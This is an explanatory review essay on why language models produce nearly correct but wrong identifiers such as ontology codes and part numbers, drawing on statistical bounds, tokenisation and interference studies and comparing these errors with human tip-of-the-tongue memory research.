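Accuracy also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-4o gave the correct code for a phenotype term 8.8% of the time, but the correct term for a code only 0.2% of the time. Papers usually give the term first and the code after it. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a sequence of tokens, which it recalls in the order they appeared in the text.

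### The statistical limit

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) derived a lower limit on how many errors a model would still make about arbitrary facts if its training data contained no mistakes and it learned from that data perfectly. Arbitrary facts are those that no rule connects to other facts.

The argument starts from the Good–Turing estimate, an old result in statistics. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a large sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a fifth of the mentions of term-code pairs in a body of text are of pairs that appear only once, then about a fifth of the mentions in new text will be of pairs missing from the original.

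A model is calibrated, as the term is used here, if the statements it produces with a given probability occur in real text about that often on average. A calibrated model must put about a fifth of its probability on pairs that were not in its training data. It cannot distinguish the true unseen pairs from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that fifth goes to false pairs.

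Formally, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, and $\widehat{MF}$, the "monofact" rate, is the number of facts that appear exactly once in them, divided by $n$. Mis measures how far the model is from perfect calibration. The ratio of true statements to false ones is at most $e^{-s}$.

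The proof assumes that:

- each document states at most one fact, and every stated fact is true;
- the documents are independent draws from a distribution that does not change;
- the training data gives no clue as to which unseen statements are true.

Suppose a million documents each give one term and its seven-digit code, and exactly 200,000 of them give a pair that appears in no other document. The monofact rate is then 20%. At 99% confidence ($\delta = 0.01$), the last term in the bound is about 0.6 percentage points. Each coded term has one right code and 9,999,999 wrong ones, so the $e^{-s}$ term is negligible. A perfectly calibrated model that writes such statements freely must therefore get at least about 19.4% of them wrong.

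The model could reproduce every once-seen pair and every repeated one and still hit the limit, because the once-seen pairs are used only to estimate how many pairs are missing.

In the 19.4% figure, each pair is also weighted by how often people mention it. A test that includes every code in an ontology once gives obscure codes far more weight, so its error rate can be much higher without contradicting the theorem.

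*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to direct questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". Its allowance for lucky guesses is 2 divided by the number of wrong answers available. If a model knows the format and the first three zeros, it still has 9,999 wrong codes to choose from. The allowance is then 0.02 percentage points, so knowing the format barely reduces the errors, though it makes them look more plausible.

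The limit applies to models trained only to predict text. Further training can make a model less calibrated and more likely to answer "I don't know", although Kalai and colleagues argue that common scoring rules discourage such answers.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one. They trained these on film records that each listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false records rose less than the monofact rate because calibration also got worse, which the formula allows for.

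Bigram models also give a simple example of how a false record can be built from true parts. Each pair of adjacent items in the record, such as a title and the director that follows it, occurred somewhere in the training data, but the full combination did not.

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. When they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times late in training, one model's rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%. For the two GPT-2 models, which generate text the way current chatbots do, repetition helped only at the start of training, when it lowered the rate by 8% to 10%.

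Kalai and Vempala's limit leaves many errors unexplained. Most publications appear in several places, such as reference lists, indexes and their authors' CVs, so there is no statistical reason why a model must invent references to them, as Kalai and Vempala say. They mention limited capacity as one possible cause of these invented references.

### When a stored fact comes out wrong

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, worked out what limited capacity does to facts that the model has seen. Their setting has $M$ facts, each with $K$ equally likely answers, and a memory of $B$ bits, so each fact gets $r = B/M$ bits. To store one arbitrary digit perfectly takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. If there are fewer bits, the smallest achievable error rate $D$ satisfies

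$$r = \log_2 K - h(D) - D\log_2(K-1)$$

where $h(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$.

Suppose a model has stored the fact that a code starts with 000, along with half the bits it needs for the other four digits. The formula gives an error rate of about 26% per digit if the model stores each digit separately, and about 43% for the whole item if it stores the four digits as one item with 10,000 possible values.

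| How the last four digits are stored | All four right | Exactly one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Digit by digit | 30% | 42% |
| As one item | 57% | About 0.2% |

Storing each digit separately produces many near misses. Storing the code as a single item produces more correct codes, but when recall fails, the result is no closer to the target than a random ending. (The first row assumes that errors in different digits are independent.) A shortage of memory therefore produces near misses only if the model stores the code in parts.

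A real model won't use the best possible compression, so the percentages are only illustrative. Wang and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B made-up names, each paired with a random digit. As they added more names, the model's error rate rose on names it had been trained on, and giving the model more adjustable weights shifted the point at which this happened. That supports the idea that facts compete for space. But each answer was a single digit, so the experiments can't show whether longer answers fail in part or as a whole.

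### Writing the string one token at a time

A model is trained to predict tokens, so it may plausibly store a code token by token. A separate program, the tokeniser, sets the token boundaries. Its vocabulary reflects which character sequences are common in text, not how an ontology or a chipmaker builds its identifiers.

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) compared how models split numbers. GPT-3's tokeniser was irregular, with a token for 710 but none for 711. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. The first two generations of Llama used one token per digit.

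| Identifier | Groups of three from the left | One token per digit |
|---|---|---|
| Tremor, HP:0001337 | 000 · 133 · 7 | 0 · 0 · 0 · 1 · 3 · 3 · 7 |
| Ataxia, HP:0001251 | 000 · 125 · 1 | 0 · 0 · 0 · 1 · 2 · 5 · 1 |
| Seizure, HP:0001250 | 000 · 125 · 0 | 0 · 0 · 0 · 1 · 2 · 5 · 0 |
| The digits of LM317 | 317 | 3 · 1 · 7 |

When a tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits, the identifiers for ataxia and seizure differ only in the single digit left over at the end, while LM317 and LM337 differ in a whole three-digit token. When each digit is its own token, the model chooses between LM317 and LM337 at the middle digit.

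Suppose again that the right answer is LM317, the regulator for positive supplies. The model uses one token per digit and has only a weak link between "positive" and the digit 1. The probabilities below are invented.

| Written so far | Most probable next token | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | LM, 98% | |
| LM | 3, 97% | |
| LM3 | 1, 55% | 3, 43% |
| LM31 or LM33 | 7, 99% | |

Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives about 52% for LM317 and 40% for LM337. Every character but one is almost certain, yet the whole answer is still close to a coin toss. If the software always takes the most probable token, the answer is LM317 every time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, about two answers in five are LM337. If the two probabilities at the third step were reversed, always taking the most probable token would produce LM337 every time, and the user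 would see no variation that might suggest an error.

This process gives the model no way to leave the doubtful digit blank. The model could output a refusal at the start, or break off partway with a statement of uncertainty. But breaking off after "LM3" is unlikely, because almost every training text continues with another digit. Kalai and Vempala argue more generally that a statement is unlikely to break off with an admission of ignorance if the training data contains few such retractions.

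A birthday is arbitrary in the same way as a code. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three answers follow the requested format, but none is in the right season.

A wrong token also becomes part of the input for predicting the next token. If a model writes "LM33" instead of "LM31", a final 7 is still just as probable, and if the model then describes the pins, it will probably give the LM337's pin order. The rest of the answer is then consistent with the mistake, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

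If later tokens depend strongly on earlier ones, a model that has generated a digit from a related part's identifier will finish that identifier, which names a real part but the wrong one. If the dependence is weak, the model may attach the ending of one part's identifier to the beginning of another's, which could produce a string like LM317KCSG3.

Always taking the most probable token can also favour identifiers that begin the same way as other likely ones. For example, a model might give the ending 137 a probability of 40%, and 250 and 251 a probability of 30% each. If each digit is a separate token, the model first chooses between 1 (40%) and 2 (60%), so it writes 2 and ends up with 250 or 251, although 137 is more probable than either. If all three digits were a single token, it would write 137.

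Kalai and colleagues argue that generating one token at a time is not the statistical cause of hallucination, since any probability distribution over whole strings can also be written as a series of next-token distributions. Their argument is compatible with these examples because it concerns the total probability a model gives to wrong strings. How the text is split into tokens and the rule for choosing each token affect which wrong string appears.

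### Digits inside the model

It is not obvious why a model that treats 317 and 337 as two separate tokens should confuse them more than any other pair. The best evidence comes from arithmetic. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) gave Llama 3 8B addition problems with answers below 1,000, each of which is a single token for this model. When the right answer was 833, as in $132 + 238 + 324 + 139$, typical errors were more like 633 or 823, which each have only one wrong digit but are off by 200 and 10. If the model had only an approximate sense of the total, its errors would tend to be closer, such as 831 or 834.

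Across problems with four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, and often it was not the last one. Only 27 of the 999 possible wrong answers between 0 and 999 (2.7%) differ from the right one in exactly one digit, counting leading zeros. The model was therefore confusing tokens that share digits, even though it handles each token as one unit.

Levy and Geva then looked for the digits in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each token. They trained probes, small models that each read one property from a hidden state. Each probe placed a digit on a circle with ten positions. On numbers outside their training data, the probes together recovered all the digits about 91% of the time. A similar probe for the whole value worked less than 1% of the time.

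To test whether the model uses this information, they gave it problems like "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, so that the 7 should become a 2. The output changed to the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A digit's position on its circle therefore affects the output, but the model probably represents the number in other ways too.

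These were sums, not recalled facts. A mistake in one column of a sum can directly produce a mistake in one digit, but a model recalling a code has no columns to add. The probes are more relevant to identifiers because they show that a three-digit token has internal parts that could be right or wrong separately. If models store the digits of a recalled code this way, which remains to be shown, they could lose individual digits, as in the compression example, even when the tokeniser keeps the digits together.

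Arithmetic also shows how strongly token boundaries can affect the position of an error. Singh and Strouse had the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 add numbers of seven to nine digits. When the sum was longer than both inputs, the model got only 8.25% of the problems right. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong. This pattern disappeared when commas grouped the digits from the right. The errors probably occurred because the tokens of the inputs didn't line up with those of the answer. Recalling a code doesn't involve adding inputs, so there is no reason to expect it to fail at the fourth digit too.

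Later work suggests that a model can lose a number as a whole as well as digit by digit. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, studied Mamba, a type of language model that compresses its input into a memory of fixed size. They trained a second model to reconstruct the input from that memory. Numbers were the part of speech most often lost, with 50.8% lost in the smallest version and 22.7% in a larger one. In one example, 42 came back as 57, with both digits wrong. The study tested memory for text the model had just read, not for its training data, and most current chatbots don't share Mamba's design.

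### Confusion between neighbours

A model may also recall a complete identifier that belongs to something else. Researchers call this interference, because items that are close together in a model's memory compete when it retrieves one of them.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) examines small models that are too narrow to hold all the facts they were trained on. In 84% to 89% of their errors, the models confused a fact with a closely related one. The errors of the middle-sized and smaller models were not simply guesses. When the widest model answered incorrectly, the right answer typically ranked third out of 4,096.

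In most of these confusions, the model kept the right subject but gave the wrong relation, as if someone asked for a gene's number and received the code of its protein. They made up 78% to 84% of all errors, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. Confusion with a neighbouring subject or answer, as when LM337 replaces LM317, accounted for at most about a tenth. These models learned artificial facts, so the proportions may be quite different for real part numbers, which come in families of similar numbers. But the study is a reason not to assume that similar identifiers are the main source of confusion.

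Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, looked for interference in a full-sized language model, Qwen2.5-7B. They used 14,267 short factual questions and counted how many near neighbours each item had in meaning. Accuracy was 100% for items with fewer than 50 neighbours, 25.7% for those with 50 to 200, and 11.3% for those with more than 1,000.

This fits the idea that neighbours compete, but it is only a correlation, and items with many neighbours may also be more obscure or come from harder kinds of question. A perfect score is surprising for a model of this size, so the first group may be small or unusual. None of the questions asked for codes.

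Interference also occurs when the facts are in the prompt. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), models read a series of changing values and had to report one of them. When older values interfered with a newer one, 56.1% of the errors were earlier values of the same item, and only 0.2% were values that had not appeared at all. A model that reads a long table of pin assignments could plausibly make the same kind of mistake, giving a real label from the wrong row.

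### Where the wrong characters should fall

Kalai and Vempala's limit concerns how many identifiers will be wrong, not which characters. The other steps lead to different predictions about where in an identifier the errors will fall, and researchers could test these by aligning each wrong identifier with the correct one.

| Source of the error | Prediction for wrong versions of HP:0001337 |
|---|---|
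| Training stored the format but not the code | "HP:", the length and probably the zeros are right; the last four digits match only by chance |
| An early token was wrong | Digits after the first mistake are wrong more often than those before it |
| The model stored digits separately and lost some | One or two digits are wrong, in any of the last four places |
| The model stored whole tokens and lost one | 133 or 7 is wrong as a unit, and a wrong 133 is rarely one digit off |
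| Another term's code interfered | The whole string is a real code, usually of a related term |

An early mistake can make later digits much less accurate. Suppose a model gets 133 right 60% of the time and, when it does, gets the final 7 right 80% of the time. When it gets 133 wrong, it gets the last digit right only by luck, about 10% of the time. Overall, it gets the last digit right in $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 52\%$ of answers. Much of the difference between this and the 60% for the middle digits comes from earlier mistakes, so it doesn't show that the model knows the last digit less well.

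Errors in part numbers should often look different, because related parts share their endings. If the second 3 in "LM337" is wrong, the final 7 is still right, and so is a suffix such as KCS if both parts use the same package. The errors should then cluster in the middle of the string, at the character that distinguishes one related part from another.

For codes written in groups of three, the most informative errors are those in which the group 133 is wrong. If the model picked among the other 999 groups at random, 2.7% of its wrong answers would be one digit off, such as 123 or 533. A much higher share would suggest that the digit-by-digit pattern seen in addition also applies to recall. Researchers would have to exclude answers that are the real codes of related terms, since interference can produce the same strings.

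Interference could work through meaning or through the digits. Tremor and ataxia are both disorders of movement, but their codes, HP:0001337 and HP:0001251, differ in three digits. If interference works through meaning, a model asked for the tremor code should sometimes give the whole ataxia code. If it works through the digits, the model should more often give a code such as HP:0001336 or HP:0001338, whatever sign of disease that code stands for.

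## Human errors in half-remembered names and numbers, compared with models' errors

People also produce names and numbers that are nearly right, and psychologists have collected such errors systematically since the 1960s. Most of their experiments used rare words or short lists of letters and digits, so the results apply only indirectly to part numbers. But the experimenters usually knew the target, so they could work out which parts people got right and how often a guess would match by chance.

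### First letters, lengths and endings

When a word is on the tip of the tongue, a person can't produce it but feels sure of knowing it and expects it to come at any moment. Brown and McNeill ran the first experiment on this state, reported in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966). They read 56 students the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism". Students who had the word on the tip of the tongue wrote down its first letter, its number of syllables and any other words that came to mind. For "sampan", they listed "Saipan" and "sarong" as similar in sound, and "barge" and "houseboat" as similar in meaning.

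The students reported 360 of these states. In 233 of them, they either recognised the answer when they heard it or had already found the word they were looking for, so Brown and McNeill could score their guesses.

| Matches the target in | Direct guess | Words similar in sound | Words similar in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 57% | 49% | 8% |
| Number of syllables | 57% | 48% | 20% |

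The last column gives the match rate for words that resemble the target only in meaning, which serves as a rough baseline. Guesses about length were less accurate for long words. The most common guess was correct for words of one, two or three syllables, but it was three for words of four or five syllables.

People also recalled some word endings. When the target ended in a standard suffix, as "philatelist" does, 30 of the 93 similar-sounding words had the same last three letters, compared with only 5 of 130 when it didn't. Brown and McNeill concluded that people probably store common endings as single units.

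They also compared letters position by position and found more matches at the beginnings and ends of words than in the middle. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because English words have less varied endings than beginnings. Koriat and Lieblich (1975) corrected for this by comparing the whole set of similar-sounding words with the whole set of targets to estimate how many matches to expect by chance at each position. This is essentially the shuffled comparison that the ontology studies lack. After the correction, matches still exceeded chance at all six positions they checked, but the first letter stood out and the other five were about equal. They concluded that only the first-letter result is very informative about how people store particular words.

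More recent work questions how much people in this state really retrieve. In experiments by Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary (2023), in *On the relationship between tip-of-the-tongue states and partial recollective experience*, students tried to answer 80 general knowledge questions. In one experiment, they volunteered partial information five times as often when the answer was on the tip of the tongue, as Scientific American reported. But each piece they volunteered was no more likely to be right than in other failures of recall, according to Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*. (Cleary is an author of both works.)

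Suppose people guess the first letter for 50 of 100 words on the tip of the tongue and for 10 of 100 other words, and a fifth of the guesses are right in each group. They get ten letters right in the first group and two in the second. Most earlier studies divided by the number of words instead of guesses, so they would have reported 10% and 2% correct rather than 20% for both.

This can't explain everything. In a 1974 experiment, Koriat and Lieblich asked people for a first letter even when they didn't know the word. *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, by Alan Brown (1991, not the Brown who worked with McNeill), reports that those guesses were right 10% of the time, compared with 71% in the tip-of-the-tongue state. Guessing S may also bias someone towards accepting "sampan" as the missing word. Brown and McNeill also considered this, and pointed to 36 cases in which students recalled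 the intended word before anyone read it out. In 20 of those cases, the student had already guessed the first letter correctly. So people probably do retrieve real fragments, at least when they are close to the word, but they are poor at telling which fragments are real. When Huebert and colleagues made everyone guess, people with a word on the tip of the tongue often indicated that they knew its first letter when their guess was wrong.

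Like the students' guesses, a model's wrong identifier can be partly right. A made-up DOI can begin with the right publisher's prefix, and a wrong phenotype code can have the right length and leading zeros. But every phenotype code has seven digits, so a model can get the length right without remembering the particular code. The students' guesses are stronger evidence of partial memory because first letters and syllable counts differ from word to word. When the format doesn't fix the length, models can get it wrong. One model wrote "ideogram-monitoring-observability" for "ideogram-observability", which made the name 11 characters too long.

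A fair comparison uses the digits that distinguish one code from another, such as the last four in HP:0001337. We can't tell from the ontology studies' scores whether the first of those digits survives more often than the rest. In Zheng and colleagues' figures for Rust crates, endings match more often than beginnings. But many crates share an ending such as "-rs", which is the same artefact that Koriat and Lieblich removed from the data on words, and the figures also use the nearest real crate instead of a known target. The evidence so far therefore doesn't establish a first-character advantage in models. It does make it plausible that models resemble people in getting endings right, because both could supply a common ending without remembering the particular name.

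### Wrong words that come back

People trying to remember a name often think of a different one, know it is wrong and still can't stop thinking of it. Alan Brown reports that in three studies of everyday tip-of-the-tongue states, a related word came to mind in 50% to 56% of cases. Reason and Lucas, who published one of these studies in 1984, found that people rated more than three quarters of the related words as more common or more recently used than the word they were looking for. They compared the related words to Cinderella's ugly stepsisters, who get in the way of the prince's search. Burke and colleagues found in 1991 that people took about three times as long to find the right word if a related one had come to mind.

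A wrong word that comes to mind may block the right one. Jones (1989), in *Back to Woodworth*, tested this idea by giving people an extra word along with the definition of each target word. People had tip-of-the-tongue states 13% of the time when the extra word only sounded like the target, 8% when it was related only in meaning, and 7% when it was unrelated. However, Jones always paired a given target with the same kind of extra word, so the targets paired with similar-sounding words may have been harder to recall.

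*Age, blocking and the tip of the tongue state* (1990) reports a similar effect in people aged 52 to 78, but it borrowed its technique from Jones's earlier work and may have the same flaw. In the first experiment of *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon* (Meyer and Bock, 1992), related words instead helped people find the target. According to Cleary and Schwartz, Kornell and Metcalfe found in 2006 that the wrong words are an effect of the tip-of-the-tongue state and not its cause. The theory that wrong words block the target therefore looks weak. The delay that Burke and colleagues found could arise because people take longer to find poorly remembered names and are also more likely to think of other names while searching for them.

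The same fragments can return days later. Oliver and Humphreys (2019), in *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat*, gave 40 students the same 70 definitions twice, a week apart. Students who couldn't find a word thought aloud for 15 seconds and then saw the answer. When a word was on the tip of the tongue in both sessions, the student repeated some piece of information in 22 of 84 cases (26%). When the student didn't know the word either time, this happened in 57 of 423 cases (13%). One student said "speedometer" for "odometer" in both sessions, but most repeated sounds were just a first letter, usually the right one. The study is good evidence that people return to the same partial state, but weaker evidence that they repeat whole wrong words.

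Models can repeat themselves even more, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with its invented skill names. The output is similar, but people and models probably repeat themselves for different reasons. Oliver and Humphreys suggest that a person's failed search strengthens the path to the wrong result. All the students in their study had seen the answers, yet 41% of unresolved tip-of-the-tongue states recurred a week later, compared with 15% of those the students had resolved for themselves. They concede that students who resolved the state had in effect met the word twice, and that students may have remembered what they said the week before.

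A model's weights don't normally change between conversations, so giving a wrong part number in one conversation doesn't make the model more likely to give it in the next. Within a conversation, the model can copy its mistake because its earlier answer is part of the prompt. Telling it the right answer helps for the rest of that conversation but not in later ones.

People also usually know that the word that keeps coming to mind is wrong, whereas a model that writes LM337 for LM317 presents it as the answer. Some models can better tell whether a name is real when asked separately, as in Spracklen and colleagues' check of package names, but writing a name doesn't include that check.

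Reason and Lucas's finding about common words suggests a test that researchers could run on the answers they already have. If stronger competitors crowd out weak targets in models too, a wrong code should usually be more common in PubMed Central than the correct one. A positive result would not show whether the common code crowded out a stored target or the model had never stored the target and guessed something common.

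### Gist without exact wording

According to Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory, people store the exact form of something separately from its gist and forget the exact form sooner. In a classic example, Jacqueline Sachs's 1967 experiment, people heard a passage and then judged whether a test sentence matched one they had heard. When about 80 syllables had followed the original sentence, they still noticed most changes of meaning but often missed changes of wording. Cleary and Schwartz see a similar idea in Brown and McNeill's term "generic recall", recovering the general features of a word without the word itself.

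Models produce answers that keep the meaning but lose the wording. "Retellai-troubleshooting" is a close paraphrase of "retellai-common-errors", but it is useless as an identifier. Giving "Physical Review A" for "Physical Review Letters" is a similar error.

It's less clear that models make these errors by forgetting. Sachs's listeners heard the meaning and the wording equally often, then forgot the wording. A model usually sees the meaning of a term far more often than its code, as Do and colleagues' counts for phenotype terms suggest. Most of the agent skills were too new to be in the training data. In these cases, the model may never have memorized the exact form. To test whether models forget exact forms sooner than meanings, researchers would have to train a model equally on both and then see which it loses first as it learns other things.

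Gist is also much less useful for codes than for sentences. When Brown and McNeill's students listed words similar in meaning to the target, only 8% of those words shared its first letter. Knowing what tremor is doesn't help someone recall the digits 1337. The nearest thing to gist in a part number is probably its family, so someone might remember that a regulator was "an LM three-something".

People can remember a quantity's rough size after they forget the exact figure. Levy and Geva found that a model's typical wrong answer in arithmetic had one wrong digit and could be off by hundreds, which suggests that models' errors don't always preserve rough size. A part number has no meaningful size, so this difference matters little for identifiers.

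### Sounds, swapped digits and old lists

The next group of errors comes mainly from tests of short-term memory, in which people see or hear a list and repeat it immediately. In *Acoustic Confusions in Immediate Memory* (1964), Conrad showed people short lists of letters and asked them to write the letters down from memory. They tended to replace letters with ones that sound similar, such as V for B, even though they had only seen them. People who heard spoken letters through noise confused much the same pairs. People apparently turn written letters into sounds to remember them.

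Sound matters for long-term memory of words too. Burke and colleagues found that the related words people thought of began with the same sound as the target 36% of the time, compared with 6% when the researchers paired words with targets at random.

A text-only model can't rehearse letters by sound, so there is no obvious reason for it to write B for V. It does learn something about sound from rhymes, misspellings and pronunciation guides, so such errors are possible. But a few examples wouldn't show that sound was the cause, because other causes can produce similar errors. For example, about a third of the wrong crate names in Zheng and colleagues' study were missing a hyphen. A person who remembered the name by its sound would probably also drop the hyphen, since it is silent, but the likelier cause in their data is faulty extraction.

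People also misremember the order of items, and Henson's *Short-Term Memory for Serial Order* (1998) covers several well-established patterns in these errors. People who recall an item in the wrong place usually put it close to the right one, so they often swap neighbouring items. Accuracy is highest at the start of a list, falls towards the middle and recovers somewhat at the end. Henson proposes that people mark each position by its distance from the start and the end, which makes positions in the middle the easiest to confuse.

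Verhoeff's *Error Detecting Decimal Codes* (1969) has the best-known error counts for decimal codes. It analysed about 12,000 errors in six-digit numbers from the Dutch postal system, excluding missing and extra digits. About 79% of the errors were a single wrong digit, and about 10% were swaps of two adjacent digits. Another 0.5% looked like mishearings, such as 30 for 13. People were probably looking at many of these numbers when they wrote them, so the counts mix memory errors with errors in copying, reading and typing.

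Swaps look rare next to single wrong digits, but they are remarkably common among errors with exactly two wrong digits. There are 15 ways to choose two of six positions and 9 wrong digits for each, so the number of ways to get exactly two digits wrong is

$$\binom{6}{2} \times 9^2 = 1{,}215$$

At most five of these (0.4%) are swaps of adjacent characters, compared with 1,237 of the 1,870 errors of this kind (66%) in Verhoeff's data.

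The same calculation gives an easy test for models. If a model gets exactly two of the last four digits of a phenotype code wrong, they would be two adjacent digits swapped by chance in about 0.6% of cases. A rate of even 5% would be a clear sign that the model had retained the digits but not their order.

Tokens should also affect which swaps occur. Suppose the tokeniser splits the tremor code into 000, 133 and 7:

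- Swapping the 1 and the 3 after it gives 000, 313 and 7, so only one token is wrong.
- Swapping the last 3 and the 7 gives 000, 137 and 3, so two tokens are wrong.

If a model stores the code by token, it should make the first swap more often than the second. We have no reason to expect the same difference in a person who has never seen the code split that way.

People recalling one list after another also sometimes include items from an earlier list, often in the same position as before. Models resemble people most closely in this kind of error. When older values interfered with a newer one in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, the model's wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same item. But those values were still in the model's prompt, whereas a person in a list experiment can no longer see the earlier list. For identifiers recalled from training, the nearest equivalent is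 giving another item's code. The small-model experiments in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* suggest that this often happens, although mostly through confusing the relation rather than the item.

### Fifty people and nine models on the same task

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues make the most direct comparison in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (May 2026). They gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, because developers use models to stand in for human users and want them to forget as people do. In one task, digit span, participants saw digits one at a time and typed them back in order. There were two sequences at each length, and the task ended after two errors at the same length. The score was the longest length at which a participant got both sequences right.

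In Wang and colleagues' study, people recalled an average of 6.88 digits, while all nine models reached the maximum of 20. Telling the models to simulate a human participant changed almost nothing. Adding a reminder that humans have limited memory and sometimes make mistakes affected only four models, all from the Qwen family.

| Model | Plain task | Told to simulate a person | Also reminded of limited memory |
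|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, two Llama 3 models, Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20 | 20 | 19.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 20 | 13.30 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 20 | 20 | 12.60 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 20 | 19.84 | 4.34 |

When the reminder did lead to errors, the models' errors differed from people's. The models' wrong answers had the right number of digits 87% of the time, compared with 55% for people's. The models often reproduced the whole sequence with one or two wrong digits in the middle (67268827499 for 67260827499, for example), which was unusual in people.

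After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71.2% of the time in people and 56.1% in the models. Missing digits could produce much of this difference, so it may not mean that one slip throws people off more than it does models. Suppose the sequence is 4819376 and someone leaves out the 1 and types 489376. The edit distance is only 1, but if the scoring compares the two position by position, everything from the third digit onwards is wrong, and every error after the first follows another error. People's answers had the wrong length much more often, so this alone would make their figure higher. The overall error rate matters too, because when errors are frequent, one is more likely to follow another.

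Wang and colleagues also built a version in which the model could keep only four short notes to answer from. This brought most of the scores closer to people's, but the answers tended to end early, as in 31034 for 31034131. After one wrong digit, the next was wrong 94.1% of the time. Both results are probably due largely to the model's instructions, which were to store one to three items per note, starting from the beginning, and to accept the loss of the rest.

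This study is strong evidence that current models don't share people's limits on immediate recall, but much weaker evidence about half-remembered identifiers. The digits were in the prompt, and the models could reproduce them perfectly until the instructions asked for human-like mistakes. The 87% therefore reflects how a few Qwen models imitate forgetting. Wang and colleagues note that their tasks don't cover semantic memory, which holds general knowledge such as what a part number refers to.

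A result from another task, repeating digits in reverse, might be more useful. Under the plain instructions, Llama 3 8B averaged only 9.08, compared with 5.90 for people. Nobody had asked it to fail, so its errors were real. Analyzing which digits it got wrong would reveal more about how models lose digits, though still not about how they recall them from training.

### Similar outputs, different causes

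The comparison with people is most useful for suggesting questions to ask about models. Even where the errors look alike, there are at least three reasons to doubt that they arise in the same way.

People's memory for words and digits depends heavily on sound, so writing B for V is a natural human error. A language model works with tokens whose boundaries follow the statistics of written text, so getting a whole three-digit group wrong is a natural error for a model. But people also divide long numbers, such as phone numbers, into groups, so errors that cluster by group don't prove that tokens caused them.

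People can also leave gaps. In a 1975 experiment by Rubin, people with a word on the tip of the tongue wrote down the letters they could recall and put dashes for the rest. They got the first letter right 50% of the time and the last letter 31% of the time. One of Oliver and Humphreys' students recalled "kaleidoscope" as "something scope". A model that answers a request for a part number normally writes a complete string, so it fills any gaps with wrong digits. This may be a habit from training rather than a fixed limit, since a model can write "LM3?7" if the prompt allows gaps, though it might not put the question mark in the right place.

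The third reason is that the tip-of-the-tongue results might not predict even people's errors with part numbers. Brown and McNeill thought that people retain the beginnings and endings of half-remembered words because English words are redundant. Changing one letter of "sextant" usually gives a non-word, such as "textant" or "sixtant", so a reader can recognise the word without storing all of it. People then attend mainly to the parts that carry the most information. Part numbers are much less redundant. For example, LM317 and LM337 are different chips. The informative character is also often in the middle, and an engineer who works with both chips may well have learned to look there first.

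### An experiment that would decide

To find out whether people and models half-remember identifiers in the same way, researchers would need to test both on the same identifiers, with the same control over each one's earlier exposure to them. No existing dataset allows this comparison, but the experiment is feasible.

The material could be 600 invented components, each with a made-up name, a short description and a random code. Because the components are invented, neither the people nor the model would have seen them before. A third of the codes would have five digits, a third six and a third seven, so that the length could not be reliably guessed. Some pairs of components would be related, and some pairs of codes would differ by only one digit, with the two kinds of similarity varied independently.

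People would each study a manageable share of the list over several days, and the model would learn the same pairs through extra training. Researchers would randomly assign each item to appear often or rarely. Equal numbers of exposures would probably not produce equal learning, since Pericharla and colleagues' model learned only 2.5% of the phenotype codes after 100 exposures. It would be better to record the exposures exactly and compare people and models when both get about half the codes right. People would be tested after a delay, and the model would be tested with none of the codes in its prompt.

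Each participant would answer in three ways, on different items:

- by giving a complete code, even if it is a guess;
- by giving a code with dashes for any digits they don't know;
- by choosing between the right code and a false one that shares some of its digits.

The third comes from a test that Brown and McNeill described but didn't run. They wondered whether someone who remembers only that a word has two syllables, starts with S and ends with T would accept "saktint" for "sextant". The person should accept it if they stored only part of the word, but reject it if they stored the whole word and just can't recall the middle. For models, the same test would distinguish a code that was never fully stored in training from one that the model stored but failed to produce.

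Researchers would then align each wrong answer with its target and sort it by type. For six-digit codes, a random wrong answer of the right length would match each type this often:

| Type of error | Chance rate | What it would suggest if far more common |
|---|---|---|
| First digit right | 10% | The beginning survives, as with words |
| Exactly one digit wrong | 0.005% | Digits are stored separately |
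| Two neighbours swapped, rest right | At most 0.0005% | Digits survive without their order |
| First three digits right | 0.1% | The code is stored in groups or recalled from left to right |
| Another component's code | At most 0.02% | Whole codes compete |

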